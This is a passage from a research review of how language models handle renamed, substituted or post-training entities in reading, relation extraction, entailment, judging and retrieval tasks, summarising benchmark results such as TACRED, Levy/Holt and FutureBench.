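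Some of that loss may come from damaged passages. In Siro and Ajayi's example, a sentence about the Normans giving their name to Normandy, in France, becomes one about the Aremu giving their name to Nairobi, in Nigeria. The new sentence is false and loses the resemblance between the two names that made the original easy to follow. They acknowledge that they cannot tell how much such faults contributed.

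They also found people, organisations and other locations harder than cities and countries, the reverse of Yan and colleagues' result for places. The evidence for this ranking is weak. It comes from leaving one type of name unchanged at a time, and BERT's score fell when cities kept their original names. Keeping more of the original text should not make a test harder, so differences of less than a point here are probably noise.

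### How general was the effect?

In Yan and colleagues' experiments, renaming lowered BERT's score on all five datasets, but the drop varied too much between datasets for a single figure to describe these models. Shwartz and colleagues saw a similar dependence on the dataset. The large RoBERTa model changed 9.8% of its answers after training on SQuAD but only 2.5% after training on Winogrande, a set of puzzles in which names are interchangeable. Models thus seem to learn heavy reliance on names from particular data, so the TriviaQA figures are not a reliable guide to models that learned from better passages or were never fine-tuned on such a dataset.

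Renamed passages are also artificial. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), a later study of reading models, used altered passages from Wikipedia's edit history, which better reflect how texts change in practice.

All the models in the renaming studies were extractive, which means they could only select words from the passage, so the results are better evidence about new names than about changed facts. An extractive model can still go wrong when a fact changes. When Longpre and colleagues replaced the answers in passages for an extractive RoBERTa, it almost never gave the old answer. But it chose something that was neither the old answer nor the new one on at least 15% of the questions it had previously got right, and on 27% of those about news articles.

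## Do models judge relations and entailments by the names in them?

In the reading tests, the answer was a name, so a model had to handle an unfamiliar name to answer. Two other tasks use names only to identify whom or what a sentence is about. In relation extraction, a model receives a sentence with two marked entities and picks the relation the sentence states between them, such as employer or place of birth, or answers that there is none. In textual entailment, it receives two statements, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. For example, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and the same holds for any other pair of companies.

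The names should therefore not matter, except that a model often needs to know what type of thing a name refers to. Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues (2025), in *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?*, give the example of an "Idaho businesswoman", which makes sense only to a reader who knows that Idaho is a place.

### How a pair of names gives the relation away

TACRED, a widely used dataset for relation extraction, has more than 106,000 items from English news and web text. Each has one of 41 relations as its label, or "no relation", which applies to about 80% of them. Researchers score models by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the relations a model reports that are correct, and recall is the share of the real relations that it finds:

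$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A model can guess many relation labels without reading the sentence. If the two names are Steve Jobs and Apple, "founder" is a good guess. Even with an unknown person and a US state, only a few relations are likely, such as where the person was born, lived or died. TACRED also repeats names often. In *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) counted only 420 different names among the subjects of its 15,509 test items. One company, ShopperTrak, was the subject of 270 items.

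They also blanked out everything except the two names, and a model could still label more than 70% of the items correctly. This is weak evidence, because a model that always answered "no relation" would do as well. Better evidence comes from two models that they trained with the names hidden: LUKE (2020), which learns about entities as well as words during pretraining, and IRE (2021), which adds each entity's type to the text. With both names and types hidden, LUKE scored 21 and IRE scored 22. Showing the types raised the scores to 45 and 61, and showing the names as well raised them to 72 and 75. Some of the gain from names may be legitimate, since a shared surname is evidence that two people are related.

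### Replacing the names in TACRED

Wang and colleagues then replaced the names of people and organisations with others of the same type, using a list of about 902,000 people and 25,000 organisations from Wikipedia. They first removed items with faulty markings, which made up more than 10% of the test set. In one, Bank of America was marked as a person.

LUKE's F1 fell from 72.7 to 45.0 and IRE's from 74.6 to 49.3. The paper's headline figure, a drop of 30% to 50%, is relative to the original score. In points, the losses were 28 and 25, which are 38% and 34% of the original scores. (The paper puts LUKE's relative loss at 44%, but this does not match its own scores.)

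These figures are close to a worst case. After each round of replacements, the researchers took the items that the model still got right, gave them new names and tested again, for up to 200 rounds. If only one random pair of names in a hundred misled a model on a certain item, its chance of getting through 200 rounds without an error would be $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. The test therefore measures how badly a model can do when someone searches for names that mislead it, and is much less informative about the effect of an ordinary new name.

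Some of the edits also removed legitimate evidence. In one item, a mother and daughter who were both called Kercher became Sanju Yadav and Matti Koistinen, so they no longer shared a surname and one had a Finnish man's name. LUKE answered that there was no relation, which was wrong because the sentence still described a mother and her daughter.

### A benchmark with more careful replacements

He, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, built a benchmark called DREB that does not search for names that fool the model under test. For each item they drew several replacements of the same type from Wikidata and used two other models to choose among them. One of these had learned to predict the relation from the names alone, and the researchers favoured names that gave it little to go on. The other, GPT-2, measured how natural each edited sentence was by its perplexity, which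 is low when each word is easy to predict from the words before it:

$$\log \text{PPL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

They kept the sentence with the lowest perplexity. The share of items with each relation stayed the same as in the original data, so a model could not raise its score simply by reporting relations more often.

They did this for TACRED and two revisions of it. TACREV corrects faulty labels, and Re-TACRED also redesigns the set of relations. The F1 scores with original and replaced names were as follows:

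| Dataset | LUKE | IRE |
|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 70.8 → 44.4 (−37%) | 71.3 → 50.9 (−29%) |
| TACREV | 80.2 → 50.6 (−37%) | 79.4 → 57.2 (−28%) |
| Re-TACRED | 88.9 → 39.4 (−56%) | 87.4 → 46.3 (−47%) |

The losses on TACRED are nearly as large as those in the 2023 study, so the 200 rounds of searching cannot fully explain the 2023 losses. Correcting faulty labels raised both models' scores but left the relative loss unchanged, so faulty labels do not explain the losses either. The models did best on Re-TACRED with the original names and lost the most there without them, so a high score on the standard test does not show that a model relies on the sentence. The edited items were still answerable, since IRE scored 70.0 on the edited version of TACRED after training designed to reduce its reliance on names.

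DREB is still a harder test than ordinary use, because He and colleagues picked names that give little help, while a real new company's name may give some. LUKE and IRE are also fine-tuned models from early in the decade, so their results do not show how a prompted model would behave.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Arzt and colleagues changed the dataset instead of the names. They fine-tuned DeBERTa and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, from 2024, on biographical relations such as birthplace, then tested them on the same relations in other data. People had labelled one training set, a corrected version of TACRED. For the other, NYT, software matched *New York Times* sentences to facts in a database, a method called distant supervision that was also used for TriviaQA.

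Llama fine-tuned on NYT scored 87 out of 100 on NYT but only 45 on TACRED, below the 58 it scored there without fine-tuning. Fine-tuned on TACRED, it scored 82 on TACRED and 62 on NYT. On a third dataset, drawn from Wikipedia, the TACRED version scored 69 and the NYT version 30.

The NYT labels help to explain this. One item gives a man's nationality, which its sentence doesn't mention. Another gives Warsaw as Henryk Tomaszewski's birthplace, though the sentence is about his death there. A model can match such labels only by using something other than what the sentence states, most obviously the names. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the names, because the datasets also differ in sentence length and in how they define "no relation". The result fits the TriviaQA finding, where poor evidence in training was associated with heavy reliance on names, and extends the pattern to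 a newer and larger model. Llama scored 52 on TACRED when shown five NYT examples in the prompt, which did less harm than fine-tuning on NYT.

### Believing the conclusion

Prompted models can also judge by names, even though they have had no such training on a dataset. McKenna and colleagues tested three of the largest models of early 2023 on entailment. LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B had only been pretrained, while GPT-3.5 had also been trained to follow instructions. Each test item, taken from the Levy/Holt dataset, has two short statements about the same two entities, and the inference works in one direction only. For example, "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand", but not the reverse. Exactly half of the 1,784 test items are entailments. The prompt included four solved examples with explanations, because without them the models did little better than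 chance.

The researchers first asked each model whether the hypothesis, on its own, was true, false or unknown. They then swapped the verb phrase in the premise for a random one that suited the same types of entity, so the right answer was almost always "no". For example, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", from which the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas" no longer follows.

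When given random premises, GPT-3.5 wrongly judged that they entailed 41.3% of the hypotheses it had labelled true and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. The researchers call this attestation bias, a model's tendency to accept that a hypothesis follows because it already labels the hypothesis true, whatever the premise. When they checked the random premises by hand, about 10% happened to entail the hypothesis. These accidental entailments inflate the error rates, but there is no obvious reason why they would double the rate for hypotheses labelled true. The bias must come from pretraining, since two of the three models had no other training.

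### Famous names and obscure names

The second experiment was the renaming test described earlier, which put typed placeholders, rare real names or frequent real names in place of the originals. Recall here is the percentage of true entailments that the model accepted:

| Names | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Placeholders | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
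| Rare names | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Frequent names | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

All three models recognised fewer entailments with frequent names than with rare ones. This is surprising, because if unfamiliar names were the problem, the rare names should have lowered scores more, just as random strings lowered scores the most in the reading tests.

McKenna and colleagues explain this by treating names as an index to a model's memory. The more text a model has seen about an entity, the more it has memorised that can interfere with a new statement about that entity. In their examples, Helsinki exports Granny Smith apples and Sloterdijk, a far less familiar name, exports oatmeal cookies. What a model has memorised about Helsinki may interfere with the first statement. It has memorised little about Sloterdijk, so it can rely more on the premise when judging the second.

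Unfamiliarity may still play some part. PaLM did worst with placeholders such as "location X", which have no stored facts attached to them, so their odd form may have hurt its performance. The difference between rare and frequent names is also less certain than the table suggests. When the experiment was repeated on RTE-1, an older entailment test with longer and more varied sentences, frequent names again gave lower recall, but only by 2.0 points for GPT-3.5 and 0.5 for PaLM. That test has 400 true entailments, so 2 points is eight items.

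### Worse judgement or more caution?

GPT-3.5's recall was 37 points lower with frequent names than with the original ones, but its precision was slightly higher, at 68.8 compared with 62.4. If the model had become worse at telling entailments from other pairs, its precision should have fallen too, so perhaps it had mainly become less likely to answer "entails".

The published figures allow a check. Because half of the items are entailments, the share of non-entailments that a model wrongly accepts, and its overall accuracy, follow from precision $P$ and recall $R$:

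$$\text{false acceptance rate} = R \times \frac{1-P}{P}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1 + R - \text{false acceptance rate}}{2}.$$

For GPT-3.5 this gives:

| Names | Entailments accepted | Non-entailments accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.3% | 55.6% | 68.3% |
| Placeholders | 75.7% | 40.6% | 67.6% |
| Rare names | 66.5% | 35.0% | 65.7% |
| Frequent names | 55.3% | 25.1% | 65.1% |

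With the original names, GPT-3.5 accepted nearly everything, including more than half of the pairs it should have rejected. With frequent names, it accepted far fewer pairs, both those it should have accepted and those it should have rejected, and its accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. By the same calculation, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for LLaMA and 8.5 for PaLM. Accuracy differs by at most about one point between rare and frequent names in all the models. Most of the fall in recall therefore came from the models becoming more likely to reject pairs in general.

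But some of the effect was a real decline in the models' ability to tell entailments from non-entailments. McKenna and colleagues also report a measure that does not depend on the threshold for calling an item an entailment. It ranks all the items by the model's confidence that they are entailments and scores the ranking from 0 (chance) to 100. On the 630 items they used to choose prompts, GPT-3.5 scored 49 with the original names, 43 with rare names and 34 with frequent ones. PaLM scored 61, 44 and 35. Frequent names also gave LLaMA its worst ranking.

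The models' extra caution is also evidence that they rely on names, because nothing else in the items had changed. Attestation bias predicts this caution, because the original items often stated familiar facts, which the models were inclined to accept, and the renamed items did not. But the 37-point fall in recall does not show that the models' ability to reason fell by the same amount.

### When belief points the wrong way

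The bias does the most harm when a valid conclusion looks false or an invalid one looks true. "Apple bought Samsung" entails "Apple owns Samsung", but a model that relies on its memory will reject the entailment. McKenna and colleagues divided the Levy/Holt items by whether answering from the model's belief about the hypothesis would be correct, and scored each group on the same 0-to-100 scale. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) did the same with two later models and no solved examples in the prompt.

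| Model | Belief gives right answer | Belief gives wrong answer | Gap | Gap with placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 57.4 | 17.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 74.2 | 48.3 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 47.6 | 11.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82.0 | 0.0 | 82.0 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 81.1 | 0.0 | 81.1 | 67.8 |

When belief pointed to the wrong answer, the two later models did no better than a system that accepts every item. GPT-4 showed a milder version of this in the 2023 study. It beat a random classifier by 14.8 points of F1 when belief pointed to the correct answer, compared with 5.6 points when it didn't.

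In the last column, placeholders close most of the gap for LLaMA and PaLM but shrink it by only about 13 points for the two models that Liu and colleagues tested. If facts stored about the names caused the whole gap, placeholders should have closed it, so something else must also make these items hard. The verbs are a likely cause.

Entailments usually run from a specific verb to a more general one, as from "whisper" to "talk", and general verbs are more common in text. A model can therefore guess that an inference holds if the second verb is more common. McKenna and colleagues found that the three models they tested used this cue, and that it affected the results more once placeholders had replaced the names. Removing the names can thus push a model from one shortcut towards another. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) reports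 that newer models use the cue too. Llama-3-70B scored 84 on items where the cue gives the right answer and 71 where it gives the wrong one. In Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning on entailment data widened the gap from 12 points to 23.

### Models of 2025

Later studies suggest that the strongest models are much less swayed by whether a conclusion is believable. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. One example is "All things with an engine need oil; cars need oil; therefore, cars have engines". Its conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. People often accept such arguments, as *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) recounts. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 100.0% right when believability matched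 validity and 99.2% when the two conflicted. The difference was under 2 points for three other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 32 for Llama 3.3 70B and 47 for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

The large differences may come more from a tendency to reject arguments than from how believable the conclusions were. Half of the syllogisms used nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and the researchers counted conclusions about these as unbelievable. Given their totals, a model that rejected every argument would show a difference of 52 points, even if believability had no effect on its answers. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. This problem does not affect the best models, which were almost always right in both groups. But the arguments were about general categories such as birds and machines, so they do not show how these models treat proper names.

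Fact-checking is closer to entailment, since the evidence serves as a premise and the claim as a hypothesis. In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 4,392 claims about news events of November 2025 and made a second version with fictional names, in which Trump, for example, became "Wannetta". They propose an overturn rate, the share of verdicts that change when only the names do, which counts changes that cancel out in the accuracy figures. But their final score multiplies this rate by the drop in accuracy, so a model whose gains and losses balance gets a zero however many verdicts changed.

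The clearest evidence on names in newer models comes from automatic grading. Developers often use a language model to judge whether an answer matches a reference answer. As in entailment, it does not matter whether the reference is true. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the names in reference answers with others of the same type and checked whether the judges still accepted answers that matched and rejected those that did not. On FreshQA, one of their four question sets, accuracy changed as follows:

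| Judge | Original reference | Random substitute | Plausible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.1 | 64.3 | 89.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.1 | 69.7 | 97.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 97.7 | 93.9 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.1 | 99.7 |

GPT-5 lost only 2.5 points with random substitutes, although its error rate doubled from 2.4% to 4.9%. The version of Qwen that reasons at length before answering also lost far less than the version that does not. Random substitutes can be absurd, so even a careful judge has some reason to suspect a mistake in the reference. With plausible substitutes, neither GPT-5 nor the reasoning version of Qwen did noticeably worse than with the originals.

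Where judges failed, they mostly rejected answers that matched the new reference, a tendency GPT-3.5 also showed with frequent names. Famous substitutes again caused more errors than obscure ones across all the judges Lee and colleagues compared. In a question about the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, for example, the substitute might be Elizabeth II or the little-known Izumi Iimura. When the new reference agreed with the judge's stored knowledge, the loss almost disappeared. Unfamiliar names cannot explain either result, but stored knowledge can, since it conflicts far more with Elizabeth II being a goalkeeper than with Iimura being one.

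## Do models follow a text that contradicts what they learned?

Suppose a large company appoints a new chief executive after a model's training ends. A user gives the model a news report of the appointment and asks who runs the company, and the model names the old chief executive. It may have ignored the report and repeated what it had learned in training. But such reports usually name the predecessor too, so the model may instead have picked the wrong name from the report. Researchers can rule out this second explanation by removing the old name from the report, though that makes the test less realistic.

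### Replacing the answer in the passage

Longpre and colleagues tested this in 2021 with T5, fine-tuned on either Natural Questions or NewsQA, using questions whose answer was a name, a date or a number. In the main test, they replaced the answer in the text with another of the same type from the same dataset. In other tests, they chose substitutes by popularity or used a different type of answer, for example replacing Saint Peter with the United Nations as the guardian of the gates of heaven.

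The model fine-tuned on Natural Questions still gave the old answer up to 20% of the time on questions it had answered correctly before the passage was edited. The model fine-tuned on NewsQA did so up to 75% of the time. The Natural Questions model rarely gave the new answer more than half the time. Many of its other answers matched neither the old answer nor the new one, and nearly half of a sample of 40 such answers did not appear in the passage.

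Most of this memory seems to have come from fine-tuning. The Natural Questions model had a memorisation ratio of 29.5% on questions from its training set. The ratio was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, but 1.5% on new questions with new answers. In the opening example, by contrast, a model would have learned the chief executive's name in pretraining.

Larger versions of T5 relied on memory more. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% for the model with 60 million weights to at least 50% for the one with 11 billion. It also rose when a search system had found less relevant passages for training.

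### Coherent and genuine passages

In later experiments, such as the one by Xie and colleagues with coherent false passages, models were much more likely to accept a text that contradicted what they had learned. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the comparison on 31 models, replacing a one-sentence false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. The probability of the false answer rose in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. Coherence may not be the only reason, because in one Pythia model, inserting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same paragraph often lowered that share.

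Models kept their old answers least often when the contradicting documents were genuine. When Kortukov and colleagues used real documents to correct wrong answers, three models from 2023 kept their old answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The models misread documents much more often than they kept their old answers. On average, Llama 2 7B repeated its old answer 1.6% of the time but gave a different wrong answer 21.3% of the time.

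When a model kept its old answer, that answer often appeared in the document. For example, a model had answered Beyoncé when asked who headlined a Super Bowl halftime show, and the document named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. Having the old answer in the document made the model 1 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep it. Kortukov and colleagues then added the old answer below the document, under the label "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, this raised the rate at which Llama 2 7B kept its answer from 0.4% to 12.0%. A report that names both the old and new chief executives creates the same difficulty.

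### What tips the balance

Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of their 31 models answered from memory more often when the false statement was about a country that people write about a lot. The pattern disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The researchers suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly, though their measure of how often a country is mentioned may not match those models' training data.

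The evidence on model size is mixed. Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models answered from memory more often, as the 2021 study had. Si and colleagues (2023), whose results Kortukov and colleagues summarise, found that larger GPT-3 models were more likely to change their answers. Larger models also have more stored facts to answer from, which complicates the comparison. Training after pretraining, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, can matter as much as size. It raised the share of answers from memory by 21 percentage points in the Instruct version of Ministral-3 and lowered it by 13 in Qwen3.

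Models are less likely to follow a text when its claim is implausible. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date in the text with a name, T5 still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data. It gave a substitute of the wrong type more often when the original answer was a name.

Giving a model several sources can make it more or less likely to adopt a new answer. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022, also summarised by Kortukov and colleagues) supplied several edited documents instead of one. Models changed their answers more readily when the search system that chose the documents was better at finding ones with the answer. But when Xie and colleagues supplied evidence for both the new answer and the memorised one, models often gave the memorised one.

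### Real changes since 2025

When a fact really changes, people write other text consistent with the change, but an artificial swap has no such supporting text. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a test that moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania. This swap contradicts so much else a model has learned that it can cause failures no real update would.

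Vietnam's administrative reform of July 2025 is a good natural test because it changed thousands of correct answers in one day. It cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34 and abolished all 696 districts. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) first asked 67 models about old addresses without giving them a passage to read. At least 20 had learned about the reform, in that they usually gave the new province when the question mentioned it. When the question didn't mention it, 14 of these 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding a recent date to the question raised this rate to as much as 100% for some models.

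Phan and Nguyen tested five models that had learned about the reform, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. When given a passage describing the new arrangement, these models gave an outdated answer less than 1% of the time. Without a passage, GPT-6-Luna had given an outdated answer to 566 of 624 undated questions about wards (the smallest administrative units) whose name and province had both changed. The five models had stored at least some of the new facts as well as the old, which probably made them more likely to follow the passage. Seven small models that had not learned about the reform are a purer test of conflict, and they gave outdated answers 2% to 19% of the time with the same kind of passage. Most of the passages were tidy sentences generated from official tables, so messier documents would probably produce more errors.

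*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform rules. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. Four Llama and Qwen models followed an up-to-date document in 97% to 100% of trials. Some of those trials may have involved no conflict, because the models already knew part of the new material.

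Outdated documents did more damage, overturning 30% of the answers that Llama had got right by itself and 37% of Qwen's. Telling the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) similarly found that old passages in a reading test led models to give outdated answers even though they had learned newer ones.

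These results on real changes mostly show less reliance on memory than the 2021 entity-swap experiments did, but the models are also newer, so the difference cannot be attributed to realism alone. By contrast, *DYNAMICQA* (2024) found that passages changed models' answers less for facts that change often than for facts that never change. The number of times a fact had been edited predicted this resistance better than the entity's popularity did. An experiment that changes a country's capital may therefore make memory look easier to override than it is for facts that change often, such as who holds an office.

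### Facts a model knows and facts it doesn't

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) measured how much knowing a fact protects a model against a false text. They took 3,629 questions about dated news events and had a language model write a plausible false passage for each. The basic prompt warned that the passage might be wrong and told the tested model to give the answer it believed. The table shows how often five models adopted the false answer. "Known" means the model had answered correctly without a passage.

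| Model | Before cutoff, known | Before cutoff, unknown | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 91.6% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 92.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1% | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 76.4% | 92.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 53.8% | 80.5% |

All five models adopted false answers much less often on questions they could answer correctly. GPT-5.1 still accepted a false answer to a third of these questions, although it was prompted to prefer what it believed. Three of the models did so for well over half of theirs. A language model graded the answers. No person checked its grades, but a second model gave the same grade to 92% of the answers in a sample.

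When given a single passage, the models of 2025 followed a false text far more often than the figures from 2021 would suggest. Memory still had a strong influence, since GPT-5.1 gave false answers less than half as often when it had learned the correct answer.

### When old and new texts appear together

A search often returns pages from different years. In the Vietnamese test, the small models gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time when they received an old and a new passage of the same kind. The range rose to 32% to 62% when the old passage was a template and the new one was a Wikipedia excerpt. For the five models that knew about the reform, the ranges were 0% to 5% with passages of the same kind and 1% to 16% with the mixed pair. These models also differed from the small ones in size or developer, so their knowledge of the reform may not explain the gap. Labelling each passage with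 its date helped the small models by at most 4 points.

An old answer is poor evidence of memorisation when the context also contains it. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with its revision date, and asked about the later date. The versions also had collection dates, one day apart, which record when someone fetched each copy and have no bearing on the answer. Swapping the collection dates, so that the older version's matched the date in the question, lowered the accuracy of five open-weight models by 38 to 51 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%.

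The researchers then repeated the swap with 128 records about invented companies and other entities, so no model could have a stored answer. The drop was even larger, at 92 to 96 points. This shows that models can give an old answer just by misusing a date. The swap had only a small effect on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 with the Wikipedia pages, and these models rarely switched to the older answer with the invented records.

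The order of the passages can also mislead a model. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on contradictory evidence and found that they consistently preferred whatever came earlier in the context. If a search system puts the older page first, this preference looks just like reliance on an old memorised fact.

Models may also fail to work out whether an old text still applies. Ahmed and colleagues gave four models the same historical document and dated the question either before or after the document's rule had lapsed. Changing the date had little effect on the answers. But when the prompt included the rule's end date, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases.

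### Should the text win?

Resisting a passage can be sensible. A reader who reads that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 would suspect an error, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have good reason to doubt their substitute answers of the wrong type. In Lai and Huang's tests, a model succeeded whenever it rejected a false answer in favour of the true one, but a test that rewards agreement with the passage would score the same behaviour as a failure.

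This objection is weaker when the task specifies which source to use. If someone asks which company must deliver the goods under a contract, the contract decides the answer. Even if the model has learned that a more famous company usually supplies such goods, or the contract looks unusual, it should still name the company in the contract. If the contract appears to contain a mistake, the model can mention that with its answer.

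Instructions can strongly affect whether a model follows the passage or its own knowledge. Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that told the model to base its answer mainly on the passage and to check the passage's reliability. On known facts, this raised GPT-5.1's rate of adopting the false answer from 33% to about 70%, and o4-mini's from 22% to about 82%. A prompt that gave priority to the model's own knowledge and warned of misleading passages lowered the rates to 13% and 14%.

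With true passages about events before the cutoff, the request to check lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model declined to answer. When the prompt put the passage first and didn't ask for a check, all five models adopted about 97% of the false answers. Lai and Huang report that result only for events after the cutoff, where the models had few correct answers of their own, so it is weaker evidence of how a model would treat a contract that contradicts something it knows well.

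## How do models handle entities that appeared after training?

A model has no memorised answer about a company founded after its training data ends. It may still fail to recognise the company's name as a name or to draw simple conclusions from a description, and a search system may not find a relevant document for the model. Researchers have tested these abilities with real text about new or unfamiliar entities. Using real text mostly avoids the errors that automatic renaming introduces, but it makes the effect of the names harder to isolate.

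### Recognising names in later news

Named entity recognition is the task of marking the names in a text and labelling each as a person, organisation, place or something else. For almost twenty years, researchers compared models for this task, called taggers, on CoNLL-2003, a collection of Reuters news articles. Nearly all its test articles date from three days in December 1996. Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, labelled a test set of about the same length from Reuters articles of December 2020. They trained more than 20 models on the original training articles and tested them on both sets. The changes in F1 below are relative to each model's score on the 1996 news:

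| Model | Change on 2020 news |
|---|---|
| LUKE, large | +1.10% |
| T5, 3 billion weights | +0.67% |
| RoBERTa, large | +0.64% |
| BERT, large | −2.01% |
| Flair | −5.57% |
| BiLSTM-CRF with ELMo | −5.72% |
| BiLSTM-CNN | −15.09% |
| BiLSTM-CRF | −20.25% |

The first four are transformers, the design behind today's language models, and the others use older recurrent networks. Within most model families, larger versions lost less.

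A lower score on new text could mean that news had changed, or that developers had spent years tuning their models to one test set. Liu and Ritter found little sign of such tuning. Across models, each extra point on the old test came with 2.7 extra points on the new one, whereas tuning to the old test should have produced less than one. They also reshuffled the 1990s articles into new training and test sets. BiLSTM-CRF scored 2.5% higher on the reshuffled test than on the original, so its performance did not drop on different test articles from the same period. They tried only one reshuffle, which may have produced an easy test set, but this could hardly hide a 20% loss.

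The age of the pretraining text mattered more. ELMo, which represents words in context, originally learned from news from about 2007 to 2011. When Liu and Ritter pretrained it on news from 2016 to 2019, the tagger's score on the 2020 articles rose from 87.1 to 90.8. Flair's loss also shrank, from 5.6% to 2.7%, though more than half of that reduction came from a lower score on the old articles. Age cannot explain the whole difference, since another tagger with much the same components as BiLSTM-CRF and word representations from the same period lost only 6.5%.

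These results are encouraging about the use of old training labels but less informative about how models handle new names. All the models were pretrained on text older than the new test articles, but for RoBERTa and T5 that text ran to about 2019, so it probably already included most people and organisations in the news in December 2020.

Results from a more recent tagger hint that it memorised names. Graehl (2026), in *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, built a system that finds personal information in 35 languages so that users can remove it. If such a tagger recognises organisations partly because it has memorised them, swapping their names during training should push it to use the rest of the sentence. In one experiment, software swapped the organisation names in half of the training examples, chosen at random each time, and F1 for organisations fell from 75.1 to 68.2.

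In a shorter experiment, Graehl continued training an existing tagger with swapped names, and its overall score stayed within 0.6 points of the version without swaps. With the most swapping, it marked 366 organisations instead of 343, but the number of correct ones rose only from 250 to 255. Graehl considers this consistent with some reliance on memorised names, but also notes that a swapped name may not fit its sentence. Such mismatches alone could explain the whole result. Changing the names in the test sentences would test reliance on memorised names more directly, and Graehl leaves a version of this, with names from other countries, as an open question.

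### Predicting text about a new entity

In *Entity Cloze By Date*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested whether models could predict what a text says about a new entity, whereas a tagger only has to recognise its name. They collected 2,106 entities that originated between 2017 and 2021, such as Apple Card and Hurricane Ida, and took sentences from their Wikipedia articles. In each sentence they blanked out a few words shortly after the name. One item reads "mRNA vaccines do not affect or reprogram", and the missing words are "DNA inside the cell". They left out people because a date of birth gives little idea of when someone became well known.

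The score is the perplexity of the missing words, so lower is better. Entities from 2020 and 2021 were new to T5 and BART, a similar model from Facebook, and mostly new to GPT-Neo, whose training text included Wikipedia as of March 2020. The researchers also tried replacing the name with "the entity", and adding a definition, the first sentence of the Wikipedia article. The table shows how much higher perplexity was for entities from 2020–21 than for those from 2017–19:

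| Model | Original sentence | Name hidden | Definition added |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 26% | 19% | 16% |
| BART | 37% | 28% | 25% |
| GPT-Neo | 20% | 7% | 17% |

All three models did worse on the newer entities, but for T5 and BART most of the difference remained when the name was hidden, so something else about the later sentences must have contributed. One difference was the mix of entities. Natural risks such as epidemics, fires and hurricanes made up 15% of the entities from 2020, compared with 3–6% in the three years before, while the share of sports entities fell from about 20% to 12%. Onoe and colleagues warn that such differences affect perplexity, so they focus on how much the definition helped.

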